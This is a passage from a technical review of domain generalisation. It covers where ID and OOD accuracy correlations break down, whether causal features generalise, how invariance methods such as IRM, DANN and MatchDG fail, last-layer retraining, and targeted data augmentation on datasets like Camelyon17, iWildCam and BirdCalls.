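|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
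| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

The X-ray models had to separate images with any finding from those with none. They were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, MIMIC. The correlation was 0.86 on all of MIMIC and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images.

### Would a search always find such a subset?

With thousands of models and tens of thousands of images, the weaker models will do better on some images by chance, and a search will select those images. The main protection is to use different models for the search and the test. The researchers divided the models into three groups, one for selecting the subset, one for adjusting the method and one for measuring the final correlation. If the subset reflected only chance results in the first group, it should not show an inverse relationship in the third.

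Similar networks might still share accidental quirks, so the researchers repeated the X-ray experiment using networks of unrelated designs for the search and the test. The conclusion held, although the strength of the correlation changed. Measuring the correlation by rank, which limits the influence of a few unusual models, gave a similar result.

Other comparisons test what kind of subset produces the effect. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the images that the most models got wrong had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain an inverse relationship. Subsets of the images least like the training images, as measured by embeddings from the pretrained model CLIP, usually still had a positive correlation. The subsets that the method selected separately at different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. The small subset in PACS also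 suggests that the search can't produce a desired result on every dataset.

These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the large subsets, but they don't establish that domain features are the cause. More accurate models could also do worse on a group of images because those images were labelled by a different convention. The collections of chest X-rays weren't all labelled in the same way, and a network that reproduces the training collections' convention more exactly will lose accuracy wherever MIMIC's differs. The comparison with the most misclassified images makes randomly wrong labels a less likely explanation, but a systematic difference between annotators would affect every group of models in the same way.

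The researchers looked for properties that the selected X-rays shared. Of these images, 39% had no finding, against 38% in the full set, so a difference in prevalence doesn't explain the result. More patients in the subset had a label for less common conditions of the lining of the lung (68% against 61%), and the subset also differed in sex, race and the presence of support devices. These differences show which patients are affected, but not which feature misleads the networks. The information needed for this comparison wasn't available for the tissue slides.

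A correlation also doesn't measure how many patients are affected, so a correlation of −0.60 could accompany a small but regular decline. For the overall trend to rise while the trend on 55,000 images falls, better models must gain more correct answers on the other 16,433 images than they lose on the subset, so accuracy on the subset must fall, on average, less than a third as fast as accuracy on the rest rises.

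The researchers also tested whether models not trained specifically on these datasets show the same pattern. They used vision-language models, which match images to written descriptions and can classify them without further training. On the selected images, these models' ID and OOD accuracies were positively correlated, from 0.62 for VLCS to nearly 1.00 for Camelyon17. This would be consistent with the other models failing because of something they learned in the training domains. The researchers warn against treating the correlation as evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may be new to the vision-language models, or both may have been in their training data.

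In the preprint, they wrote that the positive correlation is often an artefact of combining different kinds of examples. They softened this slightly in the published abstract, writing that it can be one.

### Causal features in tables of data

The debate so far concerns images, where nobody can list the features a network uses. In tabular data, each feature is a column, so researchers can choose which ones a model uses. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt chose the columns for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another.

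For each task, they used background knowledge to make two selections of features: a strict one with only clear causes of the outcome, and a wider one that also included features that are arguably causes. They compared models trained on each selection with models trained on every column. If causes have a more stable relationship with the outcome than other features do, the models that use only causes should lose less accuracy in a new domain, and might be more accurate there.

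In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features were more accurate than models trained on only the causal features, both in the training domain and in the new one. The causal models' accuracy also did not drop less from the training domain to the new one. Learning methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. The results held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for the possibility that they had misclassified some features.

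The non-causal features may have been useful in the new domains as well. Suppose a model predicts high blood pressure from a patient's age, diet and medicines. Taking a blood-pressure medicine is a consequence of the condition, but it is a good sign of it in most places. The variable Z has the same role in Jalaldoust and colleagues' calculation, where it predicts better than all the causes in the new domain. In such cases, causal models give up accuracy to protect against a change that doesn't happen.

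The shifts may also have been too mild. If a correlation weakened without reaching the break-even point, the model with all the features would still be more accurate, as in the table above at m = 1. But neither mild shifts nor the usefulness of other features explains why the causal models lost as much accuracy as the rest. In the two-feature model, a classifier that uses only the object feature loses no accuracy, however m changes.

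The most likely explanation for that drop is that the causal features were incomplete. A survey records some causes of unemployment or illness but omits many others. If the missing causes differ between domains, the relationship between the recorded causes and the outcome changes too, even if the outcome's relationship to the full set of causes is stable. Other columns can then help by acting as proxies for the missing causes. When the causal features are weak, the other features also remain useful under larger shifts between domains. If the object feature in the two-feature model separated the classes half as well, the domain feature would keep helping until it had lost about 80% of its training strength, compared with 69% before.

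If the set of causal features were incomplete, the result would be weaker evidence against causal theory, which predicts stability only for the right set of features. The result would be just as useful in practice, since anyone with a similar table would have the same incomplete set. It also doesn't carry over directly to scanners and cameras. In an X-ray, an opacity in the lung and the contrast of the image come from different sources, while many non-causal columns in a table, such as medicines, are facts about the patient. Leaving those columns out removes information about the patient, which nobody proposes to do with an X-ray.

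The study compared models trained on finite samples, where a smaller set of features can also be easier to learn from. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), which cites Nastl and Hardt, examines how useful causal invariance is when samples are finite.

### How common are harmful shifts?

Colored MNIST and the exchanged classes in Lin and colleagues' pathology experiment show that a domain feature can ruin a classifier in a new domain. There is much less evidence about how often this happens. DomainBed, the work of Miller and colleagues and the 16 tabular tasks together cover a few dozen shifts, and in most of them researchers found no sign that using fewer features would have helped on average. This is evidence against severe reversals being routine. But researchers chose these datasets largely because they were available, and several contain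 repeated collections or changes of artistic style that few users of a classifier will encounter.

OODSelect found inverse relationships in about a quarter or more of the examples in six of its seven test sets. Shares this large make it hard to infer from a good average that a classifier is safe for everyone. They aren't probabilities of failure, though, because the examples were selected using the models' mistakes, and no new hospital will have only such patients.

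Estimating the frequency would require a sample of new hospitals or cameras chosen without regard to the results, and a comparison classifier that doesn't use the domain. None of these studies has both. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change the link between a feature and the label without the researchers doing anything. Data from before and after such an event would show how much a real harmful shift reduces accuracy, but researchers would still need to find out how often such events occur.

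## Can a classifier be trained to ignore domain-dependent features?

The specialised methods in DomainBed rarely beat ordinary training, partly because most of the datasets gave them little to correct. But the methods also have weaknesses of their own. Most of them work on the representation Φ(x), the list of numbers that a network computes from an image x before its last layer, w, turns them into a prediction. If Φ(x) contained no trace of the scanner, no last layer could use the scanner. The methods therefore choose Φ and w together to minimise

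average loss of w(Φ(x)) + λ × penalty

The penalty measures how far Φ is from meeting an invariance condition, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Setting λ to zero gives pooled training.

### Four conditions

| Condition | What it requires of Φ | What the penalty needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the domain | Φ(x) has the same distribution in every domain | The domain of each image |
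| Independence given the label | Φ(x) has the same distribution in every domain within each class | The domain and label of each image |
| Same best classifier | One last layer gives the lowest possible loss on Φ(x) in every domain | The domain and label of each image |
| Same representation for the same object | Φ(x) is equal for two recordings of one object in different domains | Which images show the same object |

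Alignment methods impose the first or the second condition. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from Φ(x), and trains Φ to make those predictions inaccurate. MMD and CORAL directly measure the difference between the domains' distributions. All three methods have versions that compare only images with the same label (CDANN, C-MMD and C-CORAL).

IRM imposes the third condition. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write R_d(Φ, w) for the average loss in domain d and state the objective as

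minimise the average of R_d(Φ, w) over the training domains, such that w minimises R_d(Φ, w) in every one of them

This is hard to solve, because every candidate Φ requires a search for the best last layer in each domain. In practice IRM minimises the average over domains of

R_d(Φ, w) + λ × ‖∇_w R_d(Φ, w)‖²

The second term is the squared length of the gradient with respect to the last layer. It is zero when no small change to that layer would lower the loss in domain d.

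The penalty for the fourth condition is the sum of the distances between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) over all pairs of images that show the same object in two different domains. A representation that gave every image the same numbers would also make this penalty zero, but it would predict badly, so the loss term rules it out.

### What the conditions accept and reject

Two earlier examples show how differently the conditions behave. In the invented two-hospital example, 80% of hospital A's patients are ill and 10% of B's, the lung sign is right 75% of the time, and each scanner leaves its own mark. In the example of Mahajan and colleagues, the object feature x_c decides the label, and the classifier sees x_1 = x_c + α and x_2 = α, where the offset α belongs to the domain. These are the features that each condition accepts on the training data:

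| Feature | Independent of the domain | Independent given the label | Same best classifier | Same for the same object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sign | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scanner mark | No | No | Yes | No |
| x_c | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| x_1 = x_c + α | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the last condition accepts both object features and rejects both domain features.

The lung sign fails the first condition because it appears in 65% of A's images and 30% of B's. Imposing this condition can greatly reduce accuracy. A classifier whose representation is independent of the hospital must label the same share of patients as ill at both hospitals. The true shares are 80% and 10%, so its error rates at A and B add up to at least 70 percentage points. Its average accuracy across the two hospitals therefore can't exceed 65%, even if the images show the disease perfectly.

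IRM's condition rejects the lung sign for a related reason. A patient with the sign has a 92.3% chance of being ill at A and a 25.0% chance at B, so the best classifier differs between the two hospitals. But the condition accepts the scanner mark. Each mark occurs at only one hospital, so a last layer that predicts an 80% chance of illness for A's mark and 10% for B's is the best possible at both. The condition also accepts the whole pooled rule, because a classifier that recognises the hospital and applies the best rule for it is by definition the best in every training domain. A classifier can identify the hospital from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, so IRM's condition alone may exclude very little in that case.

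### Why independence given the label can fail

The second condition allows for differences in prevalence but not for differences between patients with the same diagnosis. In Mahajan and colleagues' example, x_c in class 1 ranges from 1 to 3 in the first training domain and from 0 to 2 in the second, and the offsets of 1 and 2 cancel this difference in x_1.

As calculated earlier, a classifier that uses x_1 is 100% accurate in training but 62.5% accurate in the test domain, where the offset is 0. A classifier that uses x_1 − x_2, which equals x_c, is 100% accurate in every domain. Yet x_1 satisfies the condition and x_1 − x_2 does not, because the ranges 1 to 3 and 0 to 2 are different.

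This failure occurs because the objects differ between domains. If x_c in class 1 ran from 0 to 2 in both training domains, x_1 would run from 1 to 3 in one and from 2 to 4 in the other, so the condition would reject x_1 and accept x_c. Mahajan and colleagues prove more generally that if the object features have the same distribution within each class in every domain, and the labels contain no errors, then a representation that meets the condition contains no information about the domain beyond what x_c contains. When one hospital has older or sicker patients than another, the penalty pushes the network to discard a real difference between patients, or to find a domain feature that cancels it.

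### The slab experiment

Equal distributions of the object features are not enough in practice. Mahajan and colleagues tested this with a version of the banded data that Shah and colleagues used to study simplicity bias. One feature places the two classes in seven alternating bands, or slabs, and agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. The other feature is simple and is positive in one class and negative in the other class. It is informative for every example in the first training domain, 90% of examples in the second, and none in the test domain.

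| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 57.6% |
| DANN / CDANN | 53.0% / 55.9% |
| MMD / C-MMD | 62.9% / 58.9% |
| CORAL / C-CORAL | 63.1% / 64.7% |
| Matching random examples of the same class | 59.5% |
| Matching examples from the same slab | 77.8% |

The slabs are equally common in both training domains, so the alignment methods could have met their conditions by using the slabs alone. But the simple feature can also meet them, because the network only has to shift the feature's values slightly until the two training distributions agree. The penalty does not constrain what happens in the test domain. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the network learns the simple feature first and that nothing in training then makes it stop using that feature.

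The winning method received the true slab of every example and the others did not, so its 13-point lead reflects that information as well as the condition. The method almost certainly didn't remove the simple feature completely, because it scored 99.9% in the first training domain, where the slabs alone would give about 90%. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for both this method and pooled training.

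### Matching without known objects

Hospitals rarely X-ray the same patient on each other's machines, so the pairs that the fourth condition needs are usually missing. MatchDG, the method that Mahajan and colleagues propose for this situation, tries to find substitutes:

1. Pair each image with a random image of the same class from another domain.
2. Train Φ to give paired images similar representations and images of different classes dissimilar ones.
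3. Every few passes through the data, pair each image again, this time with the same-class image from another domain that now has the closest representation.
4. Use the final pairs to train a classifier with the matching penalty.

For a pair j and k, step 2 minimises the contrastive loss

−log [ e^(s(j,k)/τ) / ( e^(s(j,k)/τ) + the sum over i of e^(s(j,i)/τ) ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, i runs over images of other classes, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar of them.

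The method assumes that two images of the same class from different domains have more similar object features than two images of different classes. This can easily fail in medicine, where a faint pneumonia may look more like a healthy lung than like a severe one. It also fails in the 62.5% example, where x_c can differ by 3 within class 1 while the classes touch at 0. Moving each class more than 1.5 further from the boundary makes the assumption hold, but alignment given the label still fails on the altered data.

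MatchDG's pairs can be checked directly on rotated images, because the true pairs are known. On handwritten digits, 28.9% of its pairs showed the same original image, compared with 15.8% of pairs chosen with the representation from pooled training. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 17.9% and 2.1%. With training angles of 30° and 45°, MatchDG reached 69.7% accuracy on digits, about halfway between pooled training (59.7%) and training with the true pairs (80.4%). On clothing it reached 33.0%, also a little under half of the gain from training with the true pairs. Its results were mixed on the shifted chest X-rays, where the true pairs are unknown.

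Even with true pairs, matching can fail. If a domain changes every object in the same way, as a fixed rotation does, a network can memorise how to undo each training angle. Its representation of each object is then the same in all training domains, but it still fails at a new angle. Mahajan and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for matching only when the domain's effect on an object is partly random.

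True pairs also cannot determine x_c itself, because x_c could be any invertible function of the object and the data would be the same. In the proof's example, the label is y = o and the image is x = o + o × d, where o is the object and d is the domain. If x_c = o³, replacing o with the cube root of x_c in both equations gives the same images and labels. A method can therefore aim only for some representation that stays stable for each object.

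The matching penalty has a practical advantage over IRM's because it can stay high after a network fits every training label. At that point the network's loss is close to zero in every domain, so the gradient in IRM's penalty is also close to zero, whichever features the network uses. Mahajan and colleagues observed this on rotated images, where training on the pooled data without either penalty reduced IRM's penalty while the matching penalty stayed high.

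### How many domains IRM needs

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed IRM in a model like the two-feature model above, but with any number of object features and d_e domain features. Each feature equals the label times a strength, plus normal noise. The strengths of the object features are the same everywhere, those of the domain features vary, and the share of ill patients is the same in every domain. The learner has unlimited data from E training domains. If the image mixes the features linearly and Φ is also linear, their result is a sharp threshold:

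- if E > d_e, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only object features
- if E ≤ d_e, IRM's solution relies on domain features

An invented example shows why. It has one object feature, x_c, of strength 1 and two domain features, u and v, all with noise of variance 1. The strengths of u and v are 3 and 1 in the first domain and 1 and 3 in the second, so neither is stable on its own. But their sum averages 4 in ill patients and −4 in healthy ones in both domains. The best way to use the sum is therefore the same in both, so it satisfies IRM's condition.

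IRM then learns the score x_c + 2u + 2v, which has the lowest loss of any classifier on the pooled data. Pooled training would produce the same score, so the penalty has no effect here.

| Strengths of u and v | IRM and pooled training | x_c alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1, or 1 and 3 (training) | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| 0 and 0 | 63.1% | 84.1% |
| −3 and −1 | 1.0% | 84.1% |

A third training domain with strengths 2 and 0 solves the problem. Weights a and b on u and v now give the same average in every domain only if 3a + b, a + 3b and 2a are all equal, which requires a and b to both be zero. In general, each domain after the first rules out one direction, so d_e directions require d_e + 1 domains. Colored MNIST has one domain feature, colour, and two training domains, which may be why IRM can work there. Real scanners probably differ in far more directions than there are hospitals in a typical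 pool.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with too few domains (E ≤ d_e), some classifier that uses only domain features has a lower training loss than the best classifier that uses only object features. In the example, a classifier that uses u + v is right 99.8% of the time in training.

Their result for nonlinear networks is less favourable. In high dimensions, the data of each training domain concentrate in a small region. A flexible network can use the object features inside those regions and the pooled classifier's rule everywhere else, and a penalty computed on training data will be almost the same as if it used the object features everywhere. In a new domain far enough from the training domains, such a network gives the pooled classifier's answer for nearly every input. If the link between the domain features and the label is reversed there, the network's accuracy is close to zero.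 The theorem proves that such a network exists and nearly minimises IRM's objective, but not that training would find it. Similar results hold for several later variants, including one that penalises the variance of the loss between domains.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical form of IRM, which uses a linear last layer, can miss natural invariances in very simple problems modelled on IRM's motivating examples. It can then do worse in a new domain than pooled training. These failures occur even when the learner knows each domain's exact distribution, and finite samples make them worse.

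### Are diverse domains enough?

These failures leave open whether a better algorithm could succeed whenever the domains contain enough information. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that sometimes no algorithm can in a reasonable time. They construct data in which each example has a long list of measurements and one spurious number. The label depends on a weighted sum of a few of the measurements, which the learner has to identify. An exhaustive search finds the right combination from a moderate number of examples, but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm for finding it would also solve another search problem that the researchers assume is hard.

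This result depends heavily on the assumption, and the researchers don't claim it follows from existing hardness results. In this construction, the hard part is finding the useful measurements. The spurious number is easy to detect because its covariance with the label differs between domains, and two domains are enough to see the difference. The theorem therefore describes a learner that could discard the domain feature and still have no good classifier. Zhou and colleagues also list structures that make fast recovery possible, for example when every spurious feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between domains.

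Their second set of results shows that, in a linear model with normally distributed features and d − k spurious directions, the object features are generally identifiable if the differences between domains cover all of those directions. This takes at least d − k + 1 domains, the same number as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem, although fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a more structured way. If the spurious features are related to the label in the same way in every domain, the object features can't be identified, however much data there is.

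When the differences do cover every direction, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E γ²)

where k is the number of object dimensions and γ measures how much the domains differ. Doubling γ therefore cuts the requirement to a quarter. The proof assumes certain regularity conditions instead of deriving them, and γ looks at one feature at a time. In the example with u and v, each feature's strength changes by 2 between the first two domains, which looks diverse, but their sum doesn't change at all. Zhou and colleagues need a separate assumption to exclude such cases.

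In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of object features that the learner selected correctly from 20% to 100%. Their evidence from photographs is harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, they compared pooled training and IRM with Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group (combination of bird and background) currently has the highest loss. These are the accuracies on the worst group:

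| Method | Strong link with the background | Link removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 68% | 84% |
| IRM | 74% | 86% |
| Group DRO | 79% | 87% |

The paper calls the two settings low and high diversity, but they differ mainly in the strength of the misleading link. Pooled training gained the most from the move to high diversity, so the comparison doesn't show that diversity makes IRM more useful. Both specialised methods did beat pooled training where the link was strong, and the method that was given each image's group had the larger lead.

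### Retraining only the last layer

All of these methods try to change what the network encodes, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues change only how the last layer weighs the features the network has already learned. They train a network in the usual way, freeze every layer except the last, and retrain that layer on a dataset in which all groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, the dataset has the same number of images for each combination of bird type and background. Since the earlier layers can't change, any improvement must come from information they already contained.

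The retraining set must contain examples from every group, labeled by class and cue, and the smallest group limits the size of all the others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained results similar to Group DRO's with a set a quarter as large as the original training set. They recommended using images that the network had not seen in training.

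Delzer and Bender tested the method, along with four others, under much harder conditions. For most datasets they had only 800 training images, and the cue matched the class in 98% of them, which left 8 images in each rare group. They reused training images for the last layer so that no method would receive extra data. Besides Group DRO, the comparison included three methods that rely on explanations of the network's decisions:

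- P-ClArC finds the direction in the representation that separates images with and without the cue, and projects it out.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the network for responding to it.
- CFKD generates altered images that change the network's answer. A teacher checks them, and those whose true class has not changed join the training set.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, so a classifier that relied only on the cue would score about 50%. In the second version of Camelyon17, one group was rare instead of two.

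| Dataset and cue | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17, hospital | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
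| Camelyon17, one rare group | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Retraining the last layer hardly helped on the squares or on blond hair, but this is weak evidence that the object features were missing. In most cases the network had memorised the rare images and already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, so the loss was near zero and the last layer had almost nothing to learn from. Retraining did help on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images and the network started at 81.6% on the retraining set. Accuracy on test images rose by 10 points, so at least in that case, the frozen layers contained useful information that the original last layer had underused.

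The Camelyon17 results are the most relevant to pooled hospital data, because the cue is the hospital itself. P-ClArC raised accuracy from 55.3% to 72.1% by removing a single direction, which suggests that much of the harmful information about the hospital lay along that direction. Compton and colleagues, however, found such information spread over every coordinate of their X-ray embeddings. The Camelyon17 test images came from the same two hospitals as the training images, with the groups balanced, so the results measure how much each method reduced reliance on the hospital. Images from a third hospital could still have a stain that was absent from the training data.

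CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine dataset versions that Delzer and Bender tested. Bender apparently also helped develop CFKD. Unlike the other methods, it had a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Most datasets also had only 2 validation images for each rare group, so the choice of settings was unreliable for methods that based it on group accuracy.

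Every method except CFKD needed labels showing which images contained the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels from maps of the image regions that had influenced the network. Clustering the maps automatically almost never gave usable labels, and marking out the clusters by hand gave them for only five of the nine versions. With those labels, last-layer retraining reached 76.1% on the follicles instead of 82.7%. This is less of a problem when the hospital as a whole is the cue, because pooled medical data usually record the hospital. It is still a problem when nobody recorded the cue, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, or when a hospital supplied no patients of one class, which leaves that group empty.

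## When should a classifier keep features that depend on the domain?

Most of the methods above try to remove all information about the domain. This goes too far if some of that information also helps in new domains, as habitat does in wildlife photographs where the animal is blurred or half hidden. Similarly, some insects call in the Amazon Basin but not in the other regions where researchers record birds, so hearing them in a recording narrows down which bird is singing even if its own call is faint.

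Gao and colleagues apply this argument to data augmentation, where the choice of random alterations decides which features a network can still rely on. They compare three kinds:

- Generic augmentations, such as mirroring a photograph, change features that depend on neither the domain nor the label.
- Domain-invariant augmentations randomise everything that depends on the domain, including habitat.
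- Targeted augmentations randomise the spurious domain-dependent features and preserve the robust ones.

### What the linear model predicts

The theory uses the same linear model as before, with D training domains, unlimited examples from each and p_robust robust attributes. Excess risk is again the error in new domains beyond that of the best possible linear model. Let K stand for τ²γ²‖β_robust‖²/(1 + γ²). The two main results are:

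| Features randomised in training | Excess risk in new domains | With more training domains |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious ones only (Theorem 2) | At most K × [1/D + 2(p_robust + 2) log(4D p_robust) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)] | Falls at a rate of about log D / D |
| All domain-dependent ones (Theorem 4) | Exactly K | Stays the same |

Theorem 2 requires γ² > 1, which means that domains differ more from one another than examples within a domain do. r can be any number between 0 and 1 for which D > 2(p_robust + 2) log(4D p_robust)/(1 − r)².

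Theorem 4 follows from a short calculation. If training randomises all the domain-dependent features, least squares gives them a weight of zero. The model then omits the robust attributes' entire contribution to the output, which has a variance of τ²‖β_robust‖². The best model uses noisy measurements of those attributes and still has an error of τ²‖β_robust‖²/(1 + γ²). K is the difference between these two quantities. It doesn't depend on D, because photographs from more cameras add no information about habitat if training randomises the habitat in every photograph.

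With targeted augmentation, only the spurious features get zero weight. The learner has to estimate the effects of a few robust attributes, and a moderate number of domains is enough for that. Some error remains because the variation in attributes across D sampled domains never exactly matches the variation across the whole population, but the difference shrinks as D grows.

The settings from the earlier simulation (5 robust attributes, 500 spurious ones, γ² = 10, and σ² and ‖β_robust‖² equal to 1) give K = 9.09, ten times the best model's own error of 0.91. The theorems then give these limits on the excess risk:

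| Training domains | No augmentation, at least | Spurious features randomised, at most | All domain features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6.39 | 1.29 | 9.09 |
| 250 | 4.59 | 0.30 | 9.09 |
| 400 | 1.89 | 0.12 | 9.09 |

Theorem 3 combines the lower bound for ordinary training with the upper bound for targeted augmentation, and gives simple conditions under which targeted augmentation must be better. For these settings, the conditions hold when the number of domains is between 240 and 311. In the simulations, Gao and colleagues found that targeted augmentation also had a large advantage outside that range.

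The model also shows what happens if an expert sorts the features incorrectly. If the expert randomises only 400 of the 500 spurious attributes, the problem behaves like one with 105 attributes instead of 505, and the lower bound with 50 domains falls from 8.19 to 4.76. More domains would reduce it further, to zero at 105 domains. But if the expert mistakenly randomises one of the five robust attributes, and all five matter equally, the resulting loss is K/5, or 1.82, regardless of the number of training domains. In this model, it is therefore safer not to randomise a doubtful feature when there are many training domains.

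Like Theorem 1, these results assume a linear model, unlimited data, and training and test domains from one population. They also assume that each kind of feature occupies its own inputs, so an augmentation can replace one kind without changing the others. Features in real photographs aren't separated so cleanly. The assumption of unlimited data matters too. When Gao and colleagues simulated only 5,000 examples in total, randomising all the domain features worked better than ordinary training or generic augmentation if there were few domains, and worse if there were many. Generic augmentation also helped in that case, because it made individual examples harder to memorise.

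### Targeted augmentations for photographs, tissue and bird calls

For three real datasets, the researchers designed augmentations from what they knew about the images and recordings.

In iWildCam, the augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another training camera, but only if that camera also photographed the species. An elephant might be pasted from one savanna into another, but not into a rainforest. This changes the trees and rocks while roughly preserving the habitat.

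One experiment on Camelyon17 randomly altered the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, the two dyes that laboratories use to stain tissue. This leaves the shapes of the cells intact, including those that indicate the cancer's stage.

For BirdCalls, their dataset of bird recordings, they edited spectrograms, which are pictures of sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other. They copied each bird call into another recording from the same region (the southwestern Amazon Basin, Hawaii or the northeastern United States) and varied the picture's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

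The table compares results in new domains with those of the best other method, chosen from generic augmentations and methods such as IRM, DANN and CORAL:

| Dataset and measure | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| BirdCalls, macro F1 | 31.8 | 37.8 |

On iWildCam, targeted augmentation also raised OOD performance above the line that Miller and colleagues fitted to ordinary models. Generic augmentations only moved models along the line. Domain-invariance methods also produced models above the line, but most scored lower in new domains than a network trained without augmentation.

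These gains don't show that keeping habitat helps, because changing the backgrounds at all might account for them. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with versions that ignore habitat, pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera and bird calls into recordings from any region:

| Training data | iWildCam, macro F1 in new domains | BirdCalls, macro F1 in new domains |
|---|---|---|
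| Unaltered | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Backgrounds from anywhere | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Backgrounds that preserve habitat | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Destroying the habitat information lowered performance by 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls. Both differences are nearly three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Still, most of the improvement came from randomising the backgrounds, and even the versions that ignore habitat did much better than unaltered data. But in the linear model with unlimited data, randomising every domain feature is never better than doing nothing. Real networks have limited data and may rely on background details more heavily than the model allows.

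The pasting rule also helps less when only one training camera has photographed a species. Every copy of that animal then keeps a background from the same camera, so the network can still associate the species with a particular bush. Rare species, which account for most of the loss on iWildCam, probably benefit least.

### Pretraining and automatic augmentation

The gains were smaller for CLIP, a large vision-language model. When Gao and colleagues trained it further on each dataset, targeted augmentation raised its OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1% and its macro F1 on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5.

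Smaller pretrained networks show that the benefit depends on the dataset. Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, compared self-supervised pretraining, targeted augmentation and the two together. Besides the photographs and slides, they used observations of astronomical objects whose brightness varies over time. These are the results in new domains:

| Training | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy | Astronomical objects, accuracy |
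|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.4 | 65.2% | 61.3% |
| Pretraining only | 31.2 | 91.4% | 67.8% |
| Targeted augmentation only | 36.1 | 90.5% | 67.5% |
| Both | 36.9 | 94.9% | 79.9% |

On Camelyon17, pretraining on unlabelled slides helped as much as altering the stain colours. Ye and colleagues had reached 94.7% on these slides with ordinary training and a different network, so the 15-point gain over the best other method reflects the weak starting network more than the value of the augmentation. On iWildCam, pretraining hardly helped without the new backgrounds.

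A domain-dependent feature can also guide changes to the training examples, as in the astronomical example. Experts can label only bright, nearby objects, but most of the objects to classify are faint and distant. Qu and Xie therefore simulated how each labelled object would look from further away, by stretching its timing and wavelengths and adjusting its brightness. Their general method is to find a measurable feature on which the domains differ, estimate its distribution in the new domain, and alter the training examples to match. This requires some knowledge of the new domain, which in their setting comes from unlabelled data.

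Designing such alterations by hand takes expertise, so later work has tried to automate it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, use the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The amplitudes mostly carry general appearance, such as colour and contrast, and the phases carry the outlines of things. To alter an image x₁, the method takes an image x₂ from another domain and mixes the amplitudes A in part of the spectrum:

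A_mix = (1 − λ) A(x₁) + λ A(x₂)

It keeps the phases of x₁, so the animal or cell should remain recognisable. It then blends in some pixels from x₂ to restore fine detail.

With pretrained networks, this gave OOD scores of 36.3 on iWildCam, 96.3% on Camelyon17 and 38.3 on BirdCalls. Mixing amplitudes alone gave 34.2, 95.3% and 35.1. Blending pixels alone lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 from 91.4% to 69.8%, presumably because it damages the object features. The iWildCam score is slightly below the 36.9 that Qu and Xie obtained with the same type of pretrained network, but the new method did not need outlines of the animals or a rule for preserving habitat. Explicitly protecting habitat may therefore matter less than the theory suggests, or the phases may retain enough of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on tuning the mixing ratios. They chose their settings by performance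 on separate OOD validation data, which requires labels.

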